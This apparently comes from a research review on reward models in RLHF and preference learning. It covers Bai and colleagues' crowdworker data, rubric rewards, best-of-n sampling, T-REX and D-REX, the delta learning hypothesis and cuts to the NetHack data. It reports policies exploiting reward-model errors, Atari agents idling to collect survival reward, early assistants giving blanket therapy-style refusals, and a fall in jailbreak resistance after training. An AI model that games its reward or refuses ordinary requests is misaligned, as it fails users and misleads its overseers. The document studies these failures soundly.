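Evidence on the first point comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with language models and choose between two responses at each turn. The team then fitted reward models to these choices and measured their accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

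They give three reasons for this. Telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, very good responses were rare in the training data, and two very good responses tend to have similar scores. Only the second reason is about a ceiling in the data. The third would lower the accuracy of even a perfect reward model, since judges disagree more often about close pairs.

In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy on the first reward model and used the second to check its progress. The two sets of scores agreed early on, but after about 150,000 training samples the first model rated the policy higher than the second did. The policy had begun to exploit errors particular to the first model. This happened later with larger reward models. The check may understate the problem, because both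 models were trained on the same kind of data and could share some errors.

Bai and colleagues believed that a lack of data at high scores caused the problem. Their clearest example comes from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. At each turn, the workers picked the *more* harmful response, and the chat continued from there. After the first turn, the data therefore contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The comparisons taught the reward model what to penalise but gave it little information about what makes an answer very good. Policies from early in the project answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy when a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

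The scores fit this explanation. The trained policy's harmlessness scores were already at the upper edge of those in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they planned to collect new data in which workers would choose the best response. But a flat refusal is easy to learn and may score nearly as well as anything else on harmlessness, so the missing examples may not have been the only cause.

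Their general remedy was to collect comparisons repeatedly from better policies. They trained the best policy they could, gave it to the crowdworkers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and fitted a new reward model and policy. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. The helpfulness data came from three sources of increasing quality:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
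|---|---|---|
| Initial language model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model was fitted to all three sources, yet it was least accurate on the best responses. The source of those responses was the smallest, but how close the responses are in quality may be enough to explain the lower accuracy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an accuracy of 74 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.05, and 67 per cent to a gap of 0.71. If responses from better policies are typically that much closer in quality, even a reward model with no errors would show the same drop in accuracy.

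Bai and colleagues tested whether the better responses helped by comparing two policies, each trained with a different reward model. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and the other on about 15,000 from each source, keeping the total amount of data and all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture, so better examples can improve the policy without more comparisons.

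This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the best score. The mixture raised the best score in the data, but it also widened the spread, included responses closer to those a trained policy gives, and kept a third of the data from the initial model. In the HalfCheetah experiment of McKinney and colleagues, retrained agents did worse when a larger share of the runs were good. The two results suggest that engineers should add good examples without discarding the poor ones. Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once to keep the new data diverse.

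Even the final reward model predicted larger improvements than the crowdworkers reported. Part of that gap arose because in training the policy wrote one reply to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the human tests the competing models wrote the assistant's side of the whole conversation. The gap therefore reflects more than the reward model's unreliability on good responses.

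### Rubrics written from better examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the view more directly by changing the quality of the examples used to build a reward. Their rewards were rubrics rather than networks fitted to comparisons. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each response against the list. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the response met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

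They then refined the rubrics by giving GPT-4.1 two responses to the same prompt and asking it for criteria that would separate them. In one example, a medical prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro both identified a blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric added criteria about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and about further nerves that might be affected. Only one response met them, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

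The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the "great and diverse" pairs, the researchers collected responses from 16 leading models. With four pairs, they refined the rubric in rounds, each time using the two responses that scored highest under the current version.

The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. After the policy was trained by reinforcement learning on each set of rubrics, GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. The table gives the policy's win rates in three domains. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of strong responses from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weak responses from the base model.

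| Rubrics | General win rate (%) | Health win rate (%) | Finance win rate (%) | Accuracy, strong pairs (%) | Accuracy, weak pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt only | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

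Before this training, the policy won between 5 and 11 per cent of the comparisons in these domains. Replacing one good pair with one great pair raised the win rate by about 3 to 4 points in each domain. It also raised accuracy on strong pairs by 3.6 points but lowered accuracy on weak pairs by 1.2 points. These results fit the theory well, because the better examples improved the ranking of strong responses and the policy benefited.

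The content of the new criteria also fits this view. Good pairs more often led GPT-4.1 to correct errors in a rubric or add penalties for obvious mistakes, while great pairs more often led it to split a broad criterion into parts or require better evidence. Most of these differences were small.

In longer training runs on health and finance, policies peaked early and then declined quickly when trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined from a single pair. Policies trained with rubrics refined from four great and diverse pairs declined much later.

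The comparison between one pair and four is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a version with four good pairs, so the extra rounds of refinement may account for some of the gain. The diverse pool probably raised quality as well as variety, because it used the best two responses from 16 models. The diverse pairs gave the highest win rates, but their accuracy on strong pairs was 1.3 points lower than that of the four great pairs, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts. Still, the additional benefit of diversity doesn't visibly come from greater accuracy at the top, and people who hold the coverage view would also have predicted that benefit.

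Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the final outputs, so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the examples. GPT-4.1's preferences therefore serve as the true reward, and a higher win rate may partly mean that the policy had learned those preferences. The researchers also tested the policies on benchmarks with criteria written by experts. On HealthBench, the score was 0.300 with the initial rubrics, 0.291 after refinement with one good pair, 0.316 with one great pair and 0.351 with the four diverse pairs. The finance benchmark score rose less, from 0.269 to 0.302. These scores make it less likely that the policies had only learned GPT-4.1's preferences.

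Rubrics also differ from the other reward models in this debate. A stronger model's writing style can affect the score from a network fitted to comparisons, but it affects a rubric's score only if someone writes style into the criteria. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they added stronger models' responses to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Their main experiment therefore shows the value of excellent examples for a reward that largely ignores irrelevant features.

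### Whether finer distinctions are real

The accuracy figures on strong pairs are all below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing, because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, and a short list of yes-or-no criteria often gives two strong responses the same score. If new criteria broke ties at random, half of the broken ties would become correct, so breaking ties on 18 per cent of the pairs would raise accuracy by 9 points, about as much as the rise from 40.3 to 49.2 per cent. The policies' better results suggest that the new criteria weren't random, but the accuracy figures can't show how much of the improvement came from telling better responses from worse ones.

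Some of those ties may also have been correct. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many prompts have several equally good answers, and that reward models do harm by ranking them. For a prompt requesting the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a popular reward model, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer, which is slightly more than Farah got.

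In their mathematical model, true quality comes in whole-number classes, and the learned reward is a linear function of the class plus an error smaller than half the gap between classes. Every response in a higher class then scores above every response in a lower one, so the reward model is perfect by the usual measure of accuracy. But within each class, it ranks responses entirely by the error. If the errors are evenly distributed and we treat scores within a tenth of a class gap as tied, the reward model scores only 19 per cent of equally good pairs as ties.

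The errors depend on features of the response, such as its style, so training doesn't average them out as it would random noise. A policy may learn these features more easily than it learns to give better answers. Viswanathan and colleagues simulated this by mixing a reward for style into a reward for following instructions. The policy over-optimised the style and followed instructions less well.

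Their remedy is to make the reward coarser. They run the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, measure how much the scores vary, and group responses whose scores are too close to separate reliably. The grouped rewards prevented most of the damage in the simulation. In training runs tested on instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks, they were never significantly worse than the original scores and often much better.

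This can be reconciled with the advice to make finer distinctions at the top, which it seems to contradict. Zhang and colleagues selected their main set of general prompts so that one response could be objectively better than another, and left out creative writing. For such prompts, an additional criterion can capture a real difference. Where the best responses are equally good, each one still has its own percentile in Theorem 1, and reversing two of them counts as a loss, although no user would notice. More comparisons among these responses would mainly teach the reward model the judges' incidental preferences.

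### The top of the score range in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy, so researchers can use it to measure directly what happens at the highest scores. Picking the best of several responses is harder than ordering a pair. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the most accurate conventional reward model ordered 70 per cent of pairs correctly but picked the best response only 49 per cent of the time. Much of that drop is expected, because the model has to score the best response above all the others.

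Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examine how the outcome depends on n, the number of candidates. They rank the possible responses to a prompt by learned reward, let u be a response's percentile in that ranking, and define Q(u) as the average true reward of responses at that percentile. The expected true reward of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

This has the same form as the win rate in Theorem 1, with Q in place of f⁻¹ and n u^(n−1) in place of the exponential weight. The two weights are similar near the top. With a perfect ranking and an even distribution of true rewards, the best of ten responses has an average percentile of 0.909, close to the 0.900 that training gives at 1/β = 10. But Q is an average, so the formula allows responses with the same score to differ in quality. It therefore applies to reward models that react to apologies or style.

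The winning response comes from the top 1 per cent of scores 4 per cent of the time when n is 4 and 47 per cent of the time when n is 64. Gui and colleagues prove that the true reward can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere. If Q decreases only at the very highest scores, this does little harm until n is large enough for responses with those scores to win often.

Whether Q turns downward depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward has a maximum. An extremely high score then means the response is very good, the error is very large, or both. With normally distributed errors, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is strong evidence of quality, and the true reward keeps rising towards its maximum. With Laplace errors, which have thicker tails, the true reward levels off. If the tails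 are heavier still, an extreme score is almost always due to a huge error, and the top-scoring response ends up no better than a random one.

The response that a reward model scores highest can be worse than a random one if the model's errors are largest for bad responses, even when those errors are normally distributed. Bad responses then have the most variable scores, so they get most of the extreme ones. In simulations of this case, a reward model could order 83 per cent of pairs correctly and still cause a decline in quality. This could happen in practice if responses go wrong in many unusual ways and the comparisons include only a few of them. Engineers would then need more examples of bad responses, and raising the best score in the data would help little.

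Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in a public collection with 32 responses to each prompt. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by learned reward was at least as good as the average. The six failures were all in programming. With one of those reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses gave a share of correct programs 17 percentage points lower than picking one at random.

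These results are evidence against the idea that reward models commonly fail on the best responses, at least for moderate n. However, the test is lenient, because a reward model can pass it without being able to distinguish excellent responses from good ones, which is the distinction Zhang and colleagues consider important.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues used the quality of the top eighth to predict where a lower limit on n would improve results on held-out data. This measure ranked a case that benefited above one that didn't 98.3 per cent of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy, a simpler measure, did so 97.2 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different. Only 9 of the 130 cases benefited, so a real difference would have been hard to detect. In these cases, a reward model that was accurate overall was usually also safe at the top.

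That isn't guaranteed in other settings. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a reward model for robot policies had good aggregate figures but performed poorly on the subset of behaviour that optimisation amplified. A test with 32 responses is also unlikely to reveal a rare defect. If a reward model goes wrong only in the top thousandth of its scores, a response from that range will be selected about 3 per cent of the time from 32 responses, but 63 per cent from 1,000.

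## The view that correct ordering is enough to go beyond the data

Comparing a bad attempt with a mediocre one gives information about what made the mediocre one better. If the same quality separates good attempts from mediocre ones, a reward model fitted to poor recordings can rank good attempts correctly without having seen any. People who hold this view see the ceiling as a limit on imitation, since a learner that copies its examples usually ends up about as good as they are. A learner that uses only the order of its examples may exceed that limit.

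The training data can't show whether the same quality still matters above its best score, so the view depends on assumptions about the task and how the reward model generalises.

### How comparisons can determine an unseen score

Song and colleagues give a small example in which the extrapolation works. It has three possible responses, each described by two numbers: A is (1, 0), B is (½, ½) and C is (0, 1). The true reward is a weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights of 1 and 10, so A scores 1, B scores 5.5 and C scores 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make A the best response, but the argument works only with the order used here.) Judges compare only A and B, and prefer B about 99 times in 100.

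A reward model of the same linear form learns that B is worth 4.5 more than A. Going from A to C changes both numbers in the same direction as going from A to B, but by twice as much, so the model must score C 9 points above A. It ranks C first although C appears in no comparison. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, training raises C's probability to 98.9 per cent and lowers B's from 33 per cent to 1.1 per cent, even though B won nearly every comparison.

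This explains why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less probable, which had puzzled its users. In Song and colleagues' simulation with 100 artificial responses, the responses recorded as preferred also became less probable on average, both with DPO and with a separate reward model.

This result depends on the linear form. Suppose C also has a third property, absent from A and B, that lowers its true reward by 20 points. C's true reward is then −10, and no comparison between A and B can reveal that. A linear model can place a new response relative to the recorded ones only if its difference from them is a combination of the differences between responses that judges have compared.

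Neural networks learn their own features, so researchers can't check this condition by inspecting a list of properties. They have to test it by training on poor data.

### Ranked recordings of poor play

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this with T-REX, a method that starts from a small set of recordings ranked from worst to best and uses neither the recordings' scores nor the demonstrator's actions.

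Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a neural network, so the program pairs up parts of the recordings instead. It picks two recordings at random, takes a random stretch from each, and labels the stretch from the higher-ranked recording as better. It can produce thousands of labeled pairs this way, though some labels are wrong because a good run can contain a bad stretch. The researchers fit the reward network to these labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, freeze it, and use it to train a new agent.

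They first used three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. To get poor recordings, they trained an agent on the true reward, saved a run of 1,000 steps after every five updates, and kept only the worst runs. The learned reward was the average of five networks, each trained on 5,000 pairs of 50-step stretches, plus a standard penalty for effort. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward. The table gives the distance travelled.

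| Robot | Recordings used | Best recording | Agent trained by T-REX | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
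| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The new agent outperformed the best recording in seven of the eight rows. The exception was Ant with 40 recordings, where the learned reward correlated less well with the true one. With Hopper, nine very poor runs were enough for the agent to get close to the best achievable distance.

The HalfCheetah rows also show that the best score in the training data can still matter when the agent exceeds it. The robot crawls in the nine worst runs, and the agent trained on them learned to crawl faster but didn't find the upright gait that would have taken it further. With 24 recordings, which include better gaits, the agent came much closer to the best distance. The larger set had a higher best score, a wider spread and more runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain.

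T-REX's larger training sets kept all the poor runs and added better ones, so it did not have the shortage of poor runs that McKinney and colleagues later found harmful.

### Atari games and the reward for staying alive

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used 12 recorded episodes for each of eight games and hid the score and the number of remaining lives from the network. For most games, they also required the stretch from the better episode to start no earlier than the stretch from the worse episode. This favours rewards that rise as the game progresses, so the ranking was not the only source of guidance.

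The new agents beat the best recording in seven games, but some of these recordings were easy to beat, which weakens the evidence. In a follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained agents on a constant reward of 1 for every time step, which contains no information about good play. The last column below gives these agents' scores.

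| Game | Best T-REX recording | Agent trained by T-REX | Agent with constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

Agents trained on the constant reward beat the best recording in five of the seven games where both results exist. Episodes in these games tend to last longer when the player does well, so an agent that only tries to survive picks up points. T-REX still did better than the constant reward in six of the seven. Enduro and Seaquest are the clearest cases, because a player can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing. All the agents' scores are averages for the best of three training runs, which overstates how well both methods typically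 do.

A more direct test is whether the learned reward correctly ranks play that is better than any recording. Brown and colleagues compared its predictions with true returns on such episodes and found that the two correlated well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest score to an observation in which every alien was dead, although no recorded player had killed them all.

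The predictions were worse in the other three games. In Pong, the reward model learned to reward long games that nobody clearly won. In Q*bert it extrapolated poorly, yet the agent got a very high score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. A policy's high true return therefore doesn't prove that the reward model ordered good behaviour correctly.

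The agent failed completely at Hero, and also at Montezuma's Revenge in a separate test using recordings of novice human players. In Ms Pacman, it scored 551 against a human best of 1,360. These games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives. In Breakout, breaking the fiftieth brick is much like breaking the fifth, so what separates bad play from mediocre play also separates mediocre play from good. Good play in Montezuma's Revenge, however, requires actions that may never appear in bad play.

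T-REX tolerated ranking mistakes fairly well, including about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order on Hopper. When paid online workers ranked the Atari episodes, their majority labels were 59 to 88 per cent accurate, and the agents still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. But more accurate labels did not reliably give better agents. The Beam Rider agent scored 3,457 with labels that were 63 per cent accurate, while the Pong agent fell to −13, below the best recording, with labels that were 80 per cent accurate. Whether the order holds beyond the data seems to depend on the game at least as much as on the accuracy of the labels.

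### Making a ranking by adding noise

The follow-up paper removes the need for anyone to rank recordings. Its method, D-REX, first trains a network to copy the demonstrator's actions (behavioural cloning). It then runs the clone with different levels of noise, making it act at random some of the time, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. T-REX then learns a reward from this ranking. For the robots, the researchers used one recording and made five runs at each of 20 noise levels. For Atari, they used ten recordings and made 20 runs at each of five levels.

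The clone plays about as well as the average recording, and nearly everything the method adds is worse. The added data therefore extends the range of scores downwards but hardly raises the best score. Even so, the trained agents beat the best recording in eight of nine tasks. The HalfCheetah agent's return was 973, compared with 188 for the best recording, and the Enduro agent scored 248, compared with 134. The exception was Pong, where the agent lost by 9.5 points on average and the best recording had won by 14. The constant reward also beat the best recording in three of these games, but D-REX did better than the constant reward in all of them except Pong. These results are good evidence that bad examples are valuable in their own right, which people who hold the coverage view would also expect.

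Brown and colleagues derive a condition under which an agent is sure to beat its demonstrator. Let J* be the best possible return and J_D the average return of the recordings. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let e be its largest error at any state, and let F be the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the best policy and the trained one. With a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, the trained policy beats the average recording if

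J* − J_D > F + 2e/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one, so a worse demonstrator is easier to beat. If J* is 100, γ is 0.99, e is 0.1 and F is 10, the limit is 10 + 0.2/0.01, or 30. A demonstrator who averages 60 falls short by 40, so the policy is certain to do better. A demonstrator who averages 85 falls short by only 15, so the policy is not guaranteed to do better.

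The condition gives the ordering view only limited support. Meeting it guarantees a return above that of the average recording, but not above that of the best one. Also, e is the worst error over all states, including those that no recording visits, so a reward model could order every recorded pair correctly and still fail the condition because it is inaccurate on unvisited states.

The paper also argues that rankings quickly narrow the possible rewards. When the reward is linear, each comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. If comparisons were suitably random, each would halve the remaining possibilities, and seven would eliminate 99 per cent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons of the true reward this way. Comparisons among similar poor runs probably overlap much more in the weights they rule out, so each one eliminates fewer new possibilities.

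### Whether more noise always means worse behaviour

D-REX depends on the assumption that a clone performs worse as more noise is added to its actions. The paper supports this with a simple model in which every state has one correct action and the clone picks it with probability b. If the clone acts at random with probability ε, and there are many possible actions, it makes about T × (1 − b(1 − ε)) mistakes in T steps. A clone that is right 60 per cent of the time without noise would make about 400 mistakes in 1,000 steps, rising to 700 when half its actions are random and 1,000 when all of them are.

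But this counts mistakes rather than lost reward. One wrong action can end an episode, while a hundred others may not reduce the reward at all. The model also treats the states as independent, although an early mistake affects which states come later. Still, in measurements on two robots and seven Atari games, average returns fell almost steadily as noise increased.

The paper's appendix reports an exception. In most of the Atari games, a clone with no noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it could lose the ball and never launch another. A little noise freed it, so at the lowest noise levels, more noise meant a higher return. The researchers therefore started the Atari scale at 2 per cent noise. For the robots, they discarded pairs of noisy runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable. It seems safer to rely on the order of widely separated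 noise levels than on the order of close ones.

They also added recordings in which the player does nothing and ranked them last. Without these, the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to accumulate it. The noise had produced plenty of clumsy play but no idleness, and a person had to know that it was missing. The researchers note that ranking inaction last could be wrong in a very risky task, where doing nothing may be the best choice.

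### Language models trained on weaker responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim for language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even if its own responses are already better than both.

Their first test used UltraFeedback after removing all responses written by models rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using two methods separately. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the preferred responses, while DPO uses comparisons between those same responses and the rejected ones. Over eight benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning lowered the 3B model's average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it to 59.0. The 8B model's average fell from 63.9 to 56.1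 with supervised fine-tuning but rose to 64.5 with DPO.

In a further test, no preferred response was better than what the student could already produce. The 8B model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, and its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When the researchers reversed the preference, the average fell to 63.2. These differences are small, but they are in the direction this view predicts.

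The main experiment starts from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models. Its preference data come from large models, and GPT-4o served as the judge, which alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but replaced the responses. They used one small model to write every preferred response and an even smaller one from the same family to write every rejected response, without a judge. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks. The starting model averaged 57.2.

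| Preference data | Preferred model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | various, mostly larger models | various | 63.0 |

The third row shows the main result, that data from two small models did as well as the expensive data. GPT-4o rated the preferred responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 in the original data. It also agreed with the choice based on model size 80.5 per cent of the time, so the labels were noisy but mostly right.

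Qwen 3B scored about the same as the starting model on average, but it was better on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including mathematics, where it scored 63.1 against 31.2. Those seven account for about 57 of the 67 points that the trained model gained across all the benchmarks. Much of the improvement therefore came on benchmarks where the preferred responses were probably better than the starting model's own, and the ceiling view can explain that improvement too.

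The other gains are harder to explain under the ceiling view. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the starting model scored 71.3 and Qwen 3B only 64.0, yet the trained model reached 78.6. The first row of the table is even cleaner evidence, because Qwen 1.5B clearly beat the starting model on only one benchmark, and more than half of the total gain came from the others. But the average gain in that row is only 2.1 points.

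### How good the preferred response has to be

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better preferred responses helped up to roughly the level of the model being trained, but added little beyond that. DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model gained more than imitating the 72B model, although the starting model had already been through imitation training and may have had less to gain from more of it.

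This appears to contradict the rubric experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where pairs of great responses worked better than pairs of good ones. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, whereas DPO makes a limited number of passes through fixed pairs and may stop training before fine distinctions among excellent responses matter.

Correct ordering was also not always enough. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it was before training. The training made both responses in each pair less probable. That was harmless in the example with A, B and C because the probability moved to something better. Here both responses were much better than the student's own, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training pushed the student away from good behaviour in general.

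An order that is right on average can also be wrong about a particular quality. After training on Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B, the student's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the student may have learned this weakness from the comparisons. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, and the student trained on that pair still fell to 82.0. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered resistance to 79.1, and the researchers suggest that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are partly responsible.

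### From six headings to eighty-one

One of the controlled tests shows both extrapolation and its danger. Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings before training, and they then trained it on responses with only two or three.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
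| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation lowered the model's heading count towards three. The comparison raised it to 81.1, and the control rows show that the direction of the preference caused the change. This result is very good by the experiment's definition of quality, but readers would disagree because the model had turned nearly every word into a heading.

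This could not have been prevented with the available data. Let k be the number of headings. A reward of k makes three headings worth 1 more than two. A reward of −(k − 5)²/5, which peaks at five headings, gives the same difference, because three headings score −0.8 and two score −1.8. Both rewards assign a probability of 0.73 to the recorded preference, so collecting more comparisons between two and three headings cannot distinguish them. At 81 headings, the first reward is 81 and the second is about −1,155.

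A single comparison between five headings and 20 would have separated them. The coverage view and the ceiling view agree that judges have to see examples beyond the point where a change stops being an improvement to know where that point is. The comparisons may not explain all of the overshoot, though. When the researchers had the model imitate responses with nine headings, it produced 24.6, so something else in the training also inflated the number.

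### Why two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove their claim for logistic regression, here a classifier that assigns each input to one of two classes. A student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. When the teachers agree about an input, their effects cancel, so the student learns nothing from it. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student's weights towards the better teacher's and away from the worse one's.

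In this setting, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true weights. Let s, c and r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student starts to improve if

(c − r)(1 − s²) − s × N > 0,

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors. Neither teacher has to be better than the student. With thousands of weights, two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle, so N is usually near zero. The paper's example has a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90 per cent of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

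The improvement can be tiny. In this example, if the teachers' errors are unrelated, the geometry limits the student's accuracy to 80.2 per cent, up from 80.0 at the start. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to 57 per cent, below both teachers. Training has to stop at the right moment, and the comparisons don't show when that is.

The gain is much larger when the teachers make the same kind of errors, because these mostly cancel in the difference between the teachers. If their errors point in exactly the same direction and are unrelated to the student's, the best possible accuracy is 87 per cent. This may be one reason pairs from a single model family work well, although a linear classifier is very different from a language model.

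### Evidence from training without a reward model

DPO does not fit a separate reward model, so these experiments on language models are indirect evidence about reward models. Geng and colleagues also tried SimPO, a related method that does not fit one either, and got an average of 62.4.

The evidence is still somewhat relevant because DPO fits its implicit reward with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Its success therefore shows that weak pairs contain a usable direction. DPO is arguably even the harder test, since its guarantee needs global rather than partial coverage.

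But the two methods extrapolate differently. DPO adjusts a model that was trained on a vast amount of text and can probably write better answers than it usually does. A small adjustment may be enough to make those answers more common, even if the comparisons contain little information about what makes them good. A separate reward model has to score the better answers correctly when the policy produces them, and it keeps changing the policy for as long as reinforcement learning continues.

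There is some reason to doubt that correct ordering is enough to go beyond the data. The small-model recipe takes all its responses from other models, and so did an off-policy reward model that Razin and colleagues found trained policies poorly. T-REX fit a separate reward model and checked it against better behaviour than it had seen, but only in games and simple robot tasks, where it failed whenever good play required something absent from poor play.

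## What happens when the tails of the data are cut

To test how much a reward model depends on the extremes of its data, researchers can delete them, refit the model and train a policy on the result. Klissarov and colleagues did this with the NetHack recordings from *Motif*, narrowing the spread of the data in one set of trials and lowering the best score in another. The agents did almost as well as before until the cuts were very large. This seems to count against the view that spread limits the reward model and the view that the best score does. However, the cuts also removed most of the comparisons, so it is hard to tell which loss affected the agents.

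### Two ways of cutting the NetHack recordings

The *Motif* recordings contained roughly 10,000 episodes and ten million observations. The researchers drew 500,000 pairs of observations from them at random. Llama 2 70B labelled the pairs, except for the 5 to 10 per cent in which the two messages were identical. The program recorded those as ties.

The cuts use the game score of the episode that each observation came from. These scores did not affect the labels. Their distribution has a long upper tail because an agent sometimes gets a lucky dungeon, so the highest-scoring episodes don't always contain the best play.

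Tail trimming at a percentile η works as follows:

1. Find the episode scores at percentile η and at percentile 100 − η.
2. Delete every pair in which at least one observation comes from an episode below the lower score or above the upper one.
3. Fit a new reward model to the remaining pairs and train new agents with it.

The researchers did this with η at 5, 15, 25 and 35 per cent. The return cap has a similar procedure:

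1. Choose a maximum score.
2. Delete every pair in which at least one observation comes from an episode that scored more.
3. Fit a new reward model to the remaining pairs and train new agents with it.

The caps were 1,300, 1,000, 700 and 400 points. Trimming removes both the worst and the best play, whereas a cap removes only the best.

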